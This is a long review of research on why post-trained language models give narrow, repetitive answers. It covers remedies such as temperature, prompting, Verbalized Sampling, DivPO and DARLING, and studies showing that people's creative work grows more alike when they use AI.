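Majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers to the same problem, can make a language model more accurate. On GSM8K, a vote among 16 answers raised the Olmo base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56% to 80%, but raised the tuned reasoning model's accuracy by only 0.4 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the small gain to the tuned model's near-identical answers, which add little independent evidence.

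The reasoning model also had little room to improve. It solved 93% of the problems on the first attempt, and no model in the study solved more than 97% of them even with 16 attempts at each. A single answer from the reasoning model was still more reliable than the base model's vote.

Models with equal accuracy make a fairer comparison. On algebra, two Olmo models each solved about 49% of the problems at the first attempt. One had gone straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and the other was the reasoning model with its reasoning turned off. Voting added 15 points for the first model, and 7 for the second. The first model's correct answers were about twice as varied.

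Voting helps most when a model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time. If one solves the same 60% of problems on every attempt, voting changes nothing. If the other has a 60% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, the majority of 15 attempts will be right on about 79% of problems. The vote counts only final results, so different ways of reaching the same correct result don't affect it directly.

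Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model gives the true answer 30% of the time and a popular misconception 50% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always choose the misconception. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered the reasoning model's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9% and the base model's from 10.0% to 8.6%, so post-training isn't the only cause.

When an automatic check can identify a correct answer, only one of many attempts has to succeed, so variety can matter more than accuracy on the first attempt. On HumanEval, the Olmo instruction model solved 81% of problems on the first attempt and the reasoning model solved 88%, but after 16 attempts the instruction model was ahead, 98% to 96%. On MBPP, the base model was 14 points behind the instruction model on the first attempt but slightly ahead after 16.

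### Hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. It used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For maths, it compared base models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained with RLVR.

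The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version in 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed a similar pattern.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. A base model has a 20% chance of solving the first problem on each attempt and a 2% chance of solving the second. After RLVR, the chances are 90% and 0%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the RLVR model can solve only one.

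Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. The researchers also raised the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This improved the RLVR model's performance slightly, but the base model still did better with many attempts, so less random sampling can't be the whole explanation.

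By contrast, a Qwen model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. In Olmo 3, similar training narrowed the final answers more than any other stage did. A narrower range of answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model can solve fewer problems.

The later results from Karouzos and colleagues show no loss of this kind when models get 16 attempts at each problem. The six Olmo models that had gone straight to reinforcement learning solved 77% to 81% of the algebra problems at least once, compared with 76% for the base model. They solved 52% to 58% of the geometry problems, compared with 50% for the base model. These figures are compatible with the findings of Yue and colleagues, because a base model may need far more than 16 attempts to catch up. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer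 RLVR training could take a model beyond its base.

### Which tasks need variety?

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, by Jain and colleagues, divides prompts into eight types according to the differences a user would find meaningful.

| Type of task | Example | Useful variety |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
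| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | Different outcomes |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Different methods with the same result |
| Practical problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Different approaches |
| Factual explanation | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Different factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Different creative elements, such as theme or tone |
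| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Different views |

In a small study, 22 people judged whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. Only half saw the description of useful variety for each type of task, but the two groups' judgements mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.90). The study left out maths problems because the participants lacked the necessary skills.

On maths problems, variety among correct solutions is useful only when the methods differ, but embeddings also reflect differences in wording. Some of the "genuine" narrowing among Olmo's correct solutions may therefore be a loss of different phrasings, which would matter to few students.

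The choice of measure can also exaggerate the conflict between variety and quality. When Jain and colleagues measured GPT-4o's variety by vocabulary and its quality with a general reward model, greater variety came with a large drop in quality. With measures designed for each type of task, the drop was negligible. The drop remained more noticeable for the open models, which often assigned prompts to the wrong type. The task-specific measures used language models as judges, so this is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

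### Efficient code and glowing reviews

Favouring what people like can help in one task and do harm in another. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared models' answers with the kind of human work that was probably in their training data.

For code, the researchers collected solutions from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet to 100 easy problems from a programming competition site. The models' solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human solution. Correct solutions from the models also ran faster and used less memory than correct human ones. They used a narrower range of algorithms and had much more code in common, but a user who needs one working program would probably accept that.

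The result for book reviews was much less welcome. The researchers took ten human reviews of each of 742 books from Goodreads and had models write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier labelled every review as positive or negative. The table shows how often all the reviews of a book were positive.

| Reviewer | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
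| Vicuna, trained from Llama 2 with SFT | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, trained with RLHF | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The classifier had to label every review positive or negative, so it may have mislabelled some mixed ones, but such errors can't easily explain a gap this large. A negative review of a disappointing book is not a bad answer, and a reader who sees only praise can't tell which books other readers disliked.

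Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces diversity most, but their comparison can't isolate its effect, because Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat learned from different data and Vicuna is not an earlier stage of Llama 2 Chat. However, the base model's share of books with only positive reviews is close to the human share, so most of the positivity must have come from post-training. When the researchers asked Llama 2 Chat to write as particular people, its share fell from 82% to 58%, still far above the human level.

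## Can prompting or different training widen the range again?

Models can still produce many of the missing answers, but rarely do when asked for a single answer. Asking for several answers at once brings many of them back. Raising the temperature recovers fewer, and asking for something unusual often replaces one common answer with another. In experiments, training that rewards both variety and quality has also widened the range without making the answers worse.

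### Raising the temperature

Temperature works best when a rarer answer scores almost as high as the most likely one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the gap between the scores of GPT-4o's two most likely answers on several multiple-choice tasks. The gaps ranged from 3.75 to over 16. The table shows what such gaps mean for a choice between two answers.

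| Gap in score | Chance of the rarer answer at temperature 1 | At temperature 2 | Temperature needed for a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 2.3% | 13% | 4.4 |
| 14 | 0.00008% | 0.09% | 16.5 |

The highest temperature that OpenAI's interface accepts is 2, so a user can bring back a close rival but not a distant one.

Higher temperatures also affect every token, including those where only one choice is right, such as the middle of a word or a bracket in computer code. In an invented example, a model gives 99.9% of the probability to one suitable token at each step and spreads the rest evenly over 50,000 unsuitable ones. At a temperature of 1, a 100-token answer has about a 10% chance of containing an unsuitable token. At 1.2, the chance rises to about 85%, but it is only about 6% for a three-token answer. Long answers therefore degrade before short ones. In strict formats, one wrong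 token can make the whole answer unusable.

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people and describe them in JSON. The model used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time, and raising the temperature sharply reduced the quality of the descriptions.

Raising the temperature is safer when it starts very low. In *Growing a Tail*, Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked six models for three influential people from the nineteenth century. A model's 30 answers included an average of 4.3 different people at a temperature of 0.3, and 7.8 at a temperature of 1. Ten people who replied to the same question on X gave 28 answers, with 25 different people among them.

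### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether a better prompt can widen the range further. They compared "Write a metaphor about [topic]" with five other wordings chosen in advance. One asked for a creative metaphor, one for an original metaphor without clichés, and one for inspiration from an unexpected domain. Another told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. The last told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. Fifteen models answered each wording 50 times for each of twelve topics.

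All five wordings made the embeddings more varied. Effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the embeddings vary in, rose most with the poet wording, by 66% within the average model and by 175% when Schaeffer and colleagues pooled all the models' answers. The increase in differences between models was less clear, and one of the three measures showed none.

The effect on ideas was smaller. A language model labelled the main idea of each answer, and the strongest wordings cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. If the most common idea was especially common among those answers, the true fall in its share was smaller. The researchers did not test whether the reworded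 prompts produced better or worse metaphors.

Asking for something unusual can also create a new favourite. When Parikh asked 44 models to "name an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the ordinary prompt, but durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan another 34%. Jang and colleagues saw the same pattern with numbers. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of its attempts to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of attempts.

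Varying the prompt between requests avoids relying on a single new favourite answer. Jang and colleagues tried this in simulated opinion surveys, where GPT-4o answers as people of a specified age, sex, income and so on. When they asked each question 50 times with fixed wording, a simulated person gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. The researchers then randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description, which gave 36 combinations.

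The error is the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match a real survey. Varying the prompts reduced it from 46% to 36% without extra requests. Changes to spacing and punctuation had no such effect, so the prompts had to differ meaningfully. On a smaller set of questions, varying the prompts raised the entropy of each simulated person's answers by 0.42 nats, while raising the temperature to 1.5 increased it by 0.07.

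The simulated difference between Democrats and Republicans also followed the real difference more closely, which suggests that the greater variety in the survey was not simply noise. In open-ended tasks with four smaller models, paraphrasing the prompt raised entropy by an average of 0.98 nats, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7.

Another way to vary a request is to change the language the model reasons in. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning in a mixture of languages at temperature 1 gave about as much diversity as reasoning in English at temperature 2.

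### Verbalized Sampling

In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. For example, a user can ask for five metaphors for time, and can get rarer ones by requesting only answers with a probability below 10%. The user can keep all five, or software can draw one at random, using the stated probabilities as weights. If the model gives a river metaphor 40%, a thief 20% and three others 10% each, the total is 90%, so the river has a 44% chance of being drawn.

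Zhang and colleagues, who developed the method in response to typicality bias, argue that a tuned model gives its most typical reply to any request, which is one particular joke if the request is for a single joke. The typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes can contain many. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the figures closely matched how often the states appear in a large public collection of training text. The model writes these probabilities as part of its answer instead of taking them from its token scores, so a match wasn't guaranteed.

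Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in poems, stories and jokes as asking for one answer at a time, measured by embedding distance. People also rated how similar pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Several answers per request | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
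| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, about 93% of the gain came from asking for several at once, probably because the model has its earlier jokes in context and can avoid repeating them. For stories, nearly all of the gain appeared only when the prompt also included a request for probabilities.

These writing tests pooled all the candidates, so they don't show how varied the answers would be if each user received only one. Zhang and colleagues drew single replies in simulated conversations where one speaker tries to persuade another to donate to charity. Their method produced donations closer to those of real people than ordinary prompting did.

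Verbalized Sampling's results for Tülu 3 are good evidence that training makes some answers less likely rather than deleting them. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4% for diversity on poems. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Verbalized Sampling raised the DPO model's score to about 30%, two-thirds of the base model's, without changing its weights.

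According to ratings by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the basic version of the method lowered writing quality, but less so in larger models. Versions that added step-by-step thinking or several turns of conversation improved quality in the larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety. On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state", almost all answers were still correct.

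Later work supports asking for many answers, but it is less clear whether asking for their probabilities helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did no better than a plain request for all the answers, and sometimes did worse. On simple questions, with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request scored 93% for coverage and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt scored 78%. Most of that gap seems to come from where the instructions appear, because a plain request scored only 76% when placed in the system prompt, which sets a model's general behaviour.

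*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that 300 requests for a single travel destination produced only 2 different answers, while one request for a distribution of destinations produced 35.

Models are also better at describing how people's answers vary than at varying their own in the same way. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how a whole population would answer each survey question, the error was 22%, compared with 46% for the simulated people. In *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people in psychology experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates were closer to human answers than its own repeated answers were, with a typical divergence of 0.11 versus 0.29 in experiments that used text. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same general pattern, but not in models built for behavioural science. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when it answered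 as individuals and last when it estimated the whole distribution.

These survey results show that a model has information about answers it seldom gives, but not that it would write equally good poems around them. Estimating that 10% of people hold a view is different from arguing for it well.

### Other models, web pages and direct answers

Combining several models adds little variety if they all receive an ordinary prompt. Shur-Ofry and colleagues pooled 180 answers about influential people from six models and found only 10 different people. When they raised the temperature to 1 and added "answer from diverse perspectives" after the question, the pool contained 37 different people, while a single model averaged 13.3. The pool was much larger than the set of 28 human answers, so the 37 does not show that the models were more varied than people.

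The extra variety was also limited, since almost all the television series that the models recommended were in English, whatever the prompt. Shur-Ofry and colleagues collected these answers in 2023 and early 2024, but current models' answers still overlap. In the One-Word Census, current models that avoid the most common answer usually give the same second choice. Combining models is therefore more useful when each one gets a prompt that widens its own range.

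Wright and colleagues found that adding search results to the prompt also widens the range of factual claims. This is practical for informative writing, but it doesn't show whether the model had already learned those claims in training.

Turning off a model's reasoning is a less reliable remedy. When Karouzos and colleagues tried it with the Olmo 3 reasoning models, it recovered about a sixth or less of the range that training had removed on stories and strictly formatted instructions. Accuracy also fell, by 18% on school maths problems and by 32% on geometry. Turning reasoning off may still help with short open questions, given the Census results without reasoning.

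Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used, without changing its training, cannot solve the problem alone. Their experiment supports this for one such change, removing the reasoning step. But they didn't test asking the model for several answers, which recovered much of the lost range in Tülu 3.

### Rewarding good answers that are different

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), developed by Lanchantin and colleagues, changes which pairs of answers a model learns from. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. DivPO uses the most unusual answer above a quality threshold as the preferred answer and the most common answer below the threshold as the rejected one, whereas ordinary preference training would pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO then applies the usual DPO loss.

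Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, with answers in the top quarter counting as good and those in the bottom quarter as poor. If a river metaphor scores 9 and a rare lighthouse metaphor scores 8, DivPO prefers the lighthouse metaphor. A still rarer metaphor that scores 5 is not eligible. The method can judge rarity by the model's own probabilities, by word frequency or by asking another language model.

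When inventing people, models trained with DivPO produced up to 45.6% more diversity in names, cities and occupations than those trained with ordinary DPO, with better quality scores. In a second task, where the model chose five keywords for a story with a given title, diversity rose by 74.6%, and Lanchantin and colleagues report win rates similar to those of standard methods. Both tasks have short, tightly controlled answers, so they are easier tests than full stories.

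Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put variety directly into the reward. Their method, DARLING, has the model write eight answers to each prompt. A classifier then decides which answers are essentially the same, and each answer's reward is

reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

Suppose two jokes in a group of four use the same pun, and each has a quality of 0.9. Each differs from two of the other three, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. A joke with a quality of 0.7 that differs from all the others keeps its full 0.7, so it gets a higher reward than either pun. A bad joke gains little from being unusual, because the formula multiplies quality by difference instead of adding them.

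The researchers trained two Llama assistants on 10,000 real user prompts and compared DARLING with reinforcement learning that rewards only quality. The table shows the number of different answers on NoveltyBench and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Starting model | Further training | Different answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
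| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| | Quality reward only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| | DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| | Extra reward for unlikely answers | 3.53 | 45.6% |
| | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | Quality reward only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | Extra reward for unlikely answers | 3.15 | 69.5% |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Training for quality alone removed more than half of the smaller model's range. DivPO kept most of it but lowered the win rate by about 5 percentage points. DARLING caused no such drop. It kept most of the smaller model's range, and the larger model gave 44% more different answers than before. When the original 70B model was asked where to shop for a leather wallet, its answer was "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, its answers were Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

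The diversity gains may be partly specific to NoveltyBench, because Li and colleagues trained DARLING's classifier on the same human labels that the NoveltyBench classifier learned from. The model was therefore trained on a measure very close to the one used to test it. The improvement in quality doesn't have this weakness. DARLING also improved results on competition maths problems, for both single and multiple attempts, which suggests that exploring different solutions helped the model learn.

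### Training objectives that keep several peaks

Other researchers change the training objective so that it favours keeping every good answer. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives each answer a target share of the model's output based on its reward, then penalises the squared difference between the target and actual shares. If two correct solutions earn equal rewards and the model uses one of them 90% of the time, the penalty pushes it towards an even split.

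Reinforcement learning normally minimises the KL divergence from the model to the target, which penalises missing an answer less than the divergence in the opposite direction does. Suppose a target distribution gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and a model gives only one of them. The divergence from the model to the target is 0.69, while the divergence from the target to the model is infinite because the model never gives the other answer. The divergence from the target to the model is harder to use because it requires samples from the target distribution, which nobody can sample from directly.

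Weakening the usual KL penalty is simpler but riskier. According to *SAGE* (2026), it can help a model solve more problems over many attempts, but it often makes training unstable. It can also lower accuracy on the first attempt or lead the model to exploit errors in the reward.

Some newer methods let the user control which kind of answer appears. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special tokens that each stand for a different mode of answering. *PRISM* (2026) also makes variety adjustable on request, and reports that this preserves diversity during later reinforcement learning on maths and code. Skobelev and colleagues found that training on varied human answers brought models close to human levels of variety in surveys.

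Researchers at Meta developed both DivPO and DARLING, but their papers describe experiments on released Llama models, not the training of Meta's own products. In October 2026, Parikh still described using such methods in production systems as a possibility. The wider ranges of some releases, such as DeepSeek v3.2, don't show that their developers used these methods, because many other changes in training could have widened the range.

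### Does the remedy have to come from training?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues argued that developers need to change training so that answers stay diverse without effort from users. Their evidence was that answers remained very similar under min-p sampling, which excludes tokens much less likely than the most likely one.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method, min-p, is not evidence about other methods. Some of these critics had also re-examined the human ratings that min-p's developers collected, and found no sign that it increases diversity. The critics add that *Artificial Hivemind* didn't test any change in training. Users also don't have to write better prompts themselves, because a company can reword their requests or add instructions behind the scenes.

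The critics are right that the min-p result doesn't justify the conclusion. Verbalized Sampling supports their position better than their own rewording experiment, which barely increased the number of ideas. But prompting has drawbacks that a change in training could avoid. Asking for five stories instead of one means generating about five times as much text, and a fixed instruction to be unusual can replace one overused answer with another.

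The case for training is also stronger now than in *Artificial Hivemind*, because DARLING made answers to ordinary prompts both more varied and better. Jang and colleagues, whose remedies change only the prompt, also expect a lasting solution to come from training. In OLMo 2, they found that the error in matching a requested distribution grew at every training stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 after RLVR. They suggest rewarding groups of answers, as DARLING does, because rewarding each answer separately doesn't penalize a model for repeating its best one.

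## What does concentration do to the people who use the models?

People who write or brainstorm with a language model tend to produce work that is more similar to other users' work, even when each piece gets better. In experiments, the average effect is small, and it can disappear or reverse when people see varied suggestions. Concentrated answers also make it harder to check a model's answer by asking again or asking another model.

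### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and the rest could request up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas. "Usefulness" in the table covers how well a story suited its readers and whether it could become a publishable book.

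| Difference from people writing alone | One idea on offer | Up to five ideas on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the rest of the group's stories (scale of 0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Most of the benefit went to people who had scored low on a test of naming unrelated words, while high scorers gained almost nothing. When the low scorers were offered up to five ideas, their stories improved by 10.7% in novelty and by as much as 26.6% in how well written they were, bringing them level with the high scorers' stories.

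The similarity score compares the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. Unaided stories scored about 90, so a rise of 0.87 points is an increase of about 1%. Doshi and Hauser also express the rise as 10.7% of the gap between the least and most typical unaided stories. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) mistakenly describes that figure as a 10.7% rise in similarity, which makes the effect look about ten times as large. Which group a writer was in explained only about 4% of the variation in similarity.

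The stories were probably less varied because writers stayed close to the ideas GPT-4 gave them. Stories by writers who could request one idea were 5.2% more similar to GPT-4's ideas than stories written without its help were. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the model, but readers as a group get a narrower range of stories.

### Co-writing with a base model and a tuned model

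*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) tested whether essays become more alike with any writing assistant or only with a post-trained one. In the study, 38 experienced writers produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. When working with a model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. Both models used the same sampling settings.

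The researchers had another model reduce each essay to its key points, then measured how many words those points shared with the points of other essays on the same topic. They also grouped similar points to count the distinct ones. The table uses one of their four similarity thresholds, and the order is the same with the other three.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
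| Overlap with other essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Only the essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written without a model. Writers used the two models about equally, accepting their suggestions roughly 70% of the time and letting the model write about a third of the text. The parts that people wrote themselves did not become more uniform, so the extra similarity came from the text InstructGPT wrote.

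This is good evidence that the type of model matters, but it doesn't show that a base model has no effect. Using GPT-3 increased overlap about a third as much as using InstructGPT did, and that increase might have been statistically significant in a larger experiment. The comparison also can't show which stage of post-training was responsible for the difference, because InstructGPT had been through all of them.

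The effect is probably larger when a model does more of the writing. Wan and Kalman cite an experiment in which similarity among advertisements rose more when people had a model write the text than when they had it review their own. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4.

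### Brainstorming with ChatGPT or a deck of cards

A person's own list of ideas can stay varied while different people's lists grow more alike. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) analysed ideas from 33 people. Each person did two tasks with ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down". They had eight minutes for each task, and the tasks included making a stuffed toy more fun and imagining a world with very weak gravity.

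People using ChatGPT produced about 15% more ideas, in 27% more categories, but their ideas were 0.47 standard deviations closer to the average idea of the whole group (p = 0.038). The ideas from any one person did not become measurably more alike, so ChatGPT did not seem to limit people to one line of thought.

Different people probably got similar suggestions. Of the 36 people originally recruited, 31 pasted the task straight into ChatGPT, and a model with concentrated answers will often give the same ideas in reply to the same prompt. People can notice repetition in their own list but not overlap with what others received, so Anderson and colleagues suggest that software could warn users when a suggestion is typical of the model.

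The deck of cards is also the same for everyone, but people have to interpret its advice, which leaves more room for differences between them than ChatGPT's finished-looking suggestions do. Participants took 48% of the responsibility for their ideas when using ChatGPT and 64% when using the cards. The study had no group working without any tool, so some of the gap in variety could come from the cards making ideas more varied than usual.

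### Results from 2025 and 2026

The models in these three experiments date from 2023 or earlier, but later reviews support the general finding. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a piece made with AI would be more typical than one made without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

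The effect was strongest when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the analysis also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Only a few studies covered such cases, and other things may have changed over the same years.

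People use a model in very different ways, which the average doesn't show. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier experiments covered only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users, and mostly showed that diversity can fall rather than how to preserve it.

### When AI suggestions don't narrow the range

Doshi and Hauser had used the same prompt for every writer in their short-story experiment. Wan and Kalman repeated the experiment with more varied suggestions. When they ran the original prompt 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had GPT-4o write 300 plots in the roles of ten invented people, including a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Plots from different roles had an average similarity of 83.

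The 97 people in the new experiment wrote alone, with one of these plots on offer or with up to five.

| Difference in similarity from people writing alone | One idea on offer | Up to five ideas on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser, same prompt for everyone | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Wan and Kalman, ten roles | −0.49 | −0.36 |

Neither decrease was statistically significant. Another analysis found significantly more variety with one idea, but a more conservative version did not. With about 32 stories per group, the experiment is too small to show that AI ideas widened the range, though its results are hard to reconcile with an increase in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's. The experiment had no group that received plots from the original prompt, so differences in the participants or the model could also explain the change.

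Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues found that AI ideas can increase variety (*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, 2024). More than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries each looked at example ideas and then suggested one creative use for an object, such as a tyre. The examples came either entirely from earlier participants or partly from ChatGPT, and each new answer became an example for later participants in the same condition.

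When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, participants' ideas differed more from each other, and the variety grew faster as the chain continued. A few ChatGPT examples did not have this effect. Neither amount made individual ideas more creative, according to an automatic score that agreed closely with human ratings for these objects.

The comparison group may explain why this result differs from Doshi and Hauser's. Their unaided writers saw no examples, while everyone in the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues saw some. People who see only each other's ideas may start to copy them, and outside suggestions could interrupt that. AI ideas could therefore be less varied than those of people working alone, yet still add variety to a group whose members influence each other. Ashkinaze's volunteers also only read the AI ideas, without asking for help or pasting in text.

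### After the AI is gone

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) used two experiments, with 1,100 participants in total, to test whether help from a model affects what people later do on their own. In one experiment, people had two minutes to list creative uses for each object. For the first three objects, they received seven ideas from GPT-4o, seven general strategies from it, or no help. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute before working on another object without help.

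Neither kind of help made people's later, unaided ideas more original or more numerous, and in some comparisons those ideas were less original and less varied. The lasting similarity came from the strategies, perhaps because people can apply a strategy to any object, while a suggested use for a shoe does little to help them think of uses for a bottle.

In the other experiment, participants had to find a single word that connects three given words. They did better while they had GPT-4o's help, but those who had received guidance then did worse alone than those who had never had help. The test came soon after the help ended, so it can't show a lasting loss of ability.

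*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 students over a longer period. Those who used ChatGPT did better on creative tasks over five days. On the 7th and 30th days, without ChatGPT, their performance was back at its starting level, but their ideas were still more alike than before. The study is small, and de Rooij and Biskjaer also treat a lasting effect as a possibility that needs more research.

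### Estimating the effect without testing users

Experiments on people are slow and must be repeated for each new model. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) propose a way to estimate, before a model is released, the risk that it will make people's ideas more alike. People's ideas overlap even without AI, so the method measures only the overlap that a model would add.

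For a given task, let *κ_H* be the average similarity between answers from two different people, and *κ_A* the average similarity between two separate answers from the model. The excess crowding is

Δ = max(0, *κ_A* − *κ_H*)

and the model's diversity relative to people is

*ρ* = (1 − *κ_A*) / (1 − *κ_H*)

If *ρ* is 1 or more, the model's answers are at least as varied as people's and there is no excess crowding. Slogans for a new smartphone had a similarity of 0.60 when people wrote them and 0.93 when GPT-5.4 did. Excess crowding was therefore 0.33, and *ρ* was 0.07/0.40, or about 0.18.

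The human answers were 87 very short stories from Reddit, 3,047 unusual uses for objects from 109 people, and 659 slogans from 95 people. Three models answered each prompt 50 times. The researchers then gave the models 32 different personality profiles to write from. The table shows *ρ* with and without the profiles.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.37 → 0.62 | 0.49 → 0.70 | 0.45 → 0.72 |
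| Unusual uses | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.31 → 0.74 | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| Slogans | 0.18 → 0.93 | 0.67 → 0.96 | 0.66 → 0.93 |

With the ordinary prompt, every model's answers were less varied than people's on every task. The profiles increased variety in eight of the nine cases, which agrees with Wan and Kalman's finding that varied roles produce more varied plots.

These figures rely on embeddings, but comparing them with a human baseline addresses much of Schaeffer and colleagues' objection that any two answers to one question look alike. The researchers also sorted the unusual uses into concepts as a check, so that two answers either matched or didn't. On that measure *ρ* was 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.94 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A *ρ* of 0.72 means that at least 28% of Claude's pairs of answers expressed the same use, even though these scores look close to human.

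For unusual uses and slogans, the comparison may be somewhat biased against the models. People wrote lists, while the models gave one idea per request, and the later ideas on a list are often less obvious than the first. The stories don't have this problem, because each author wrote only one.

Azad and Baten also estimate what crowding costs a user when *X* other people use the same model:

share of the value of being distinctive that is lost = 1 − exp(−*X*Δ)

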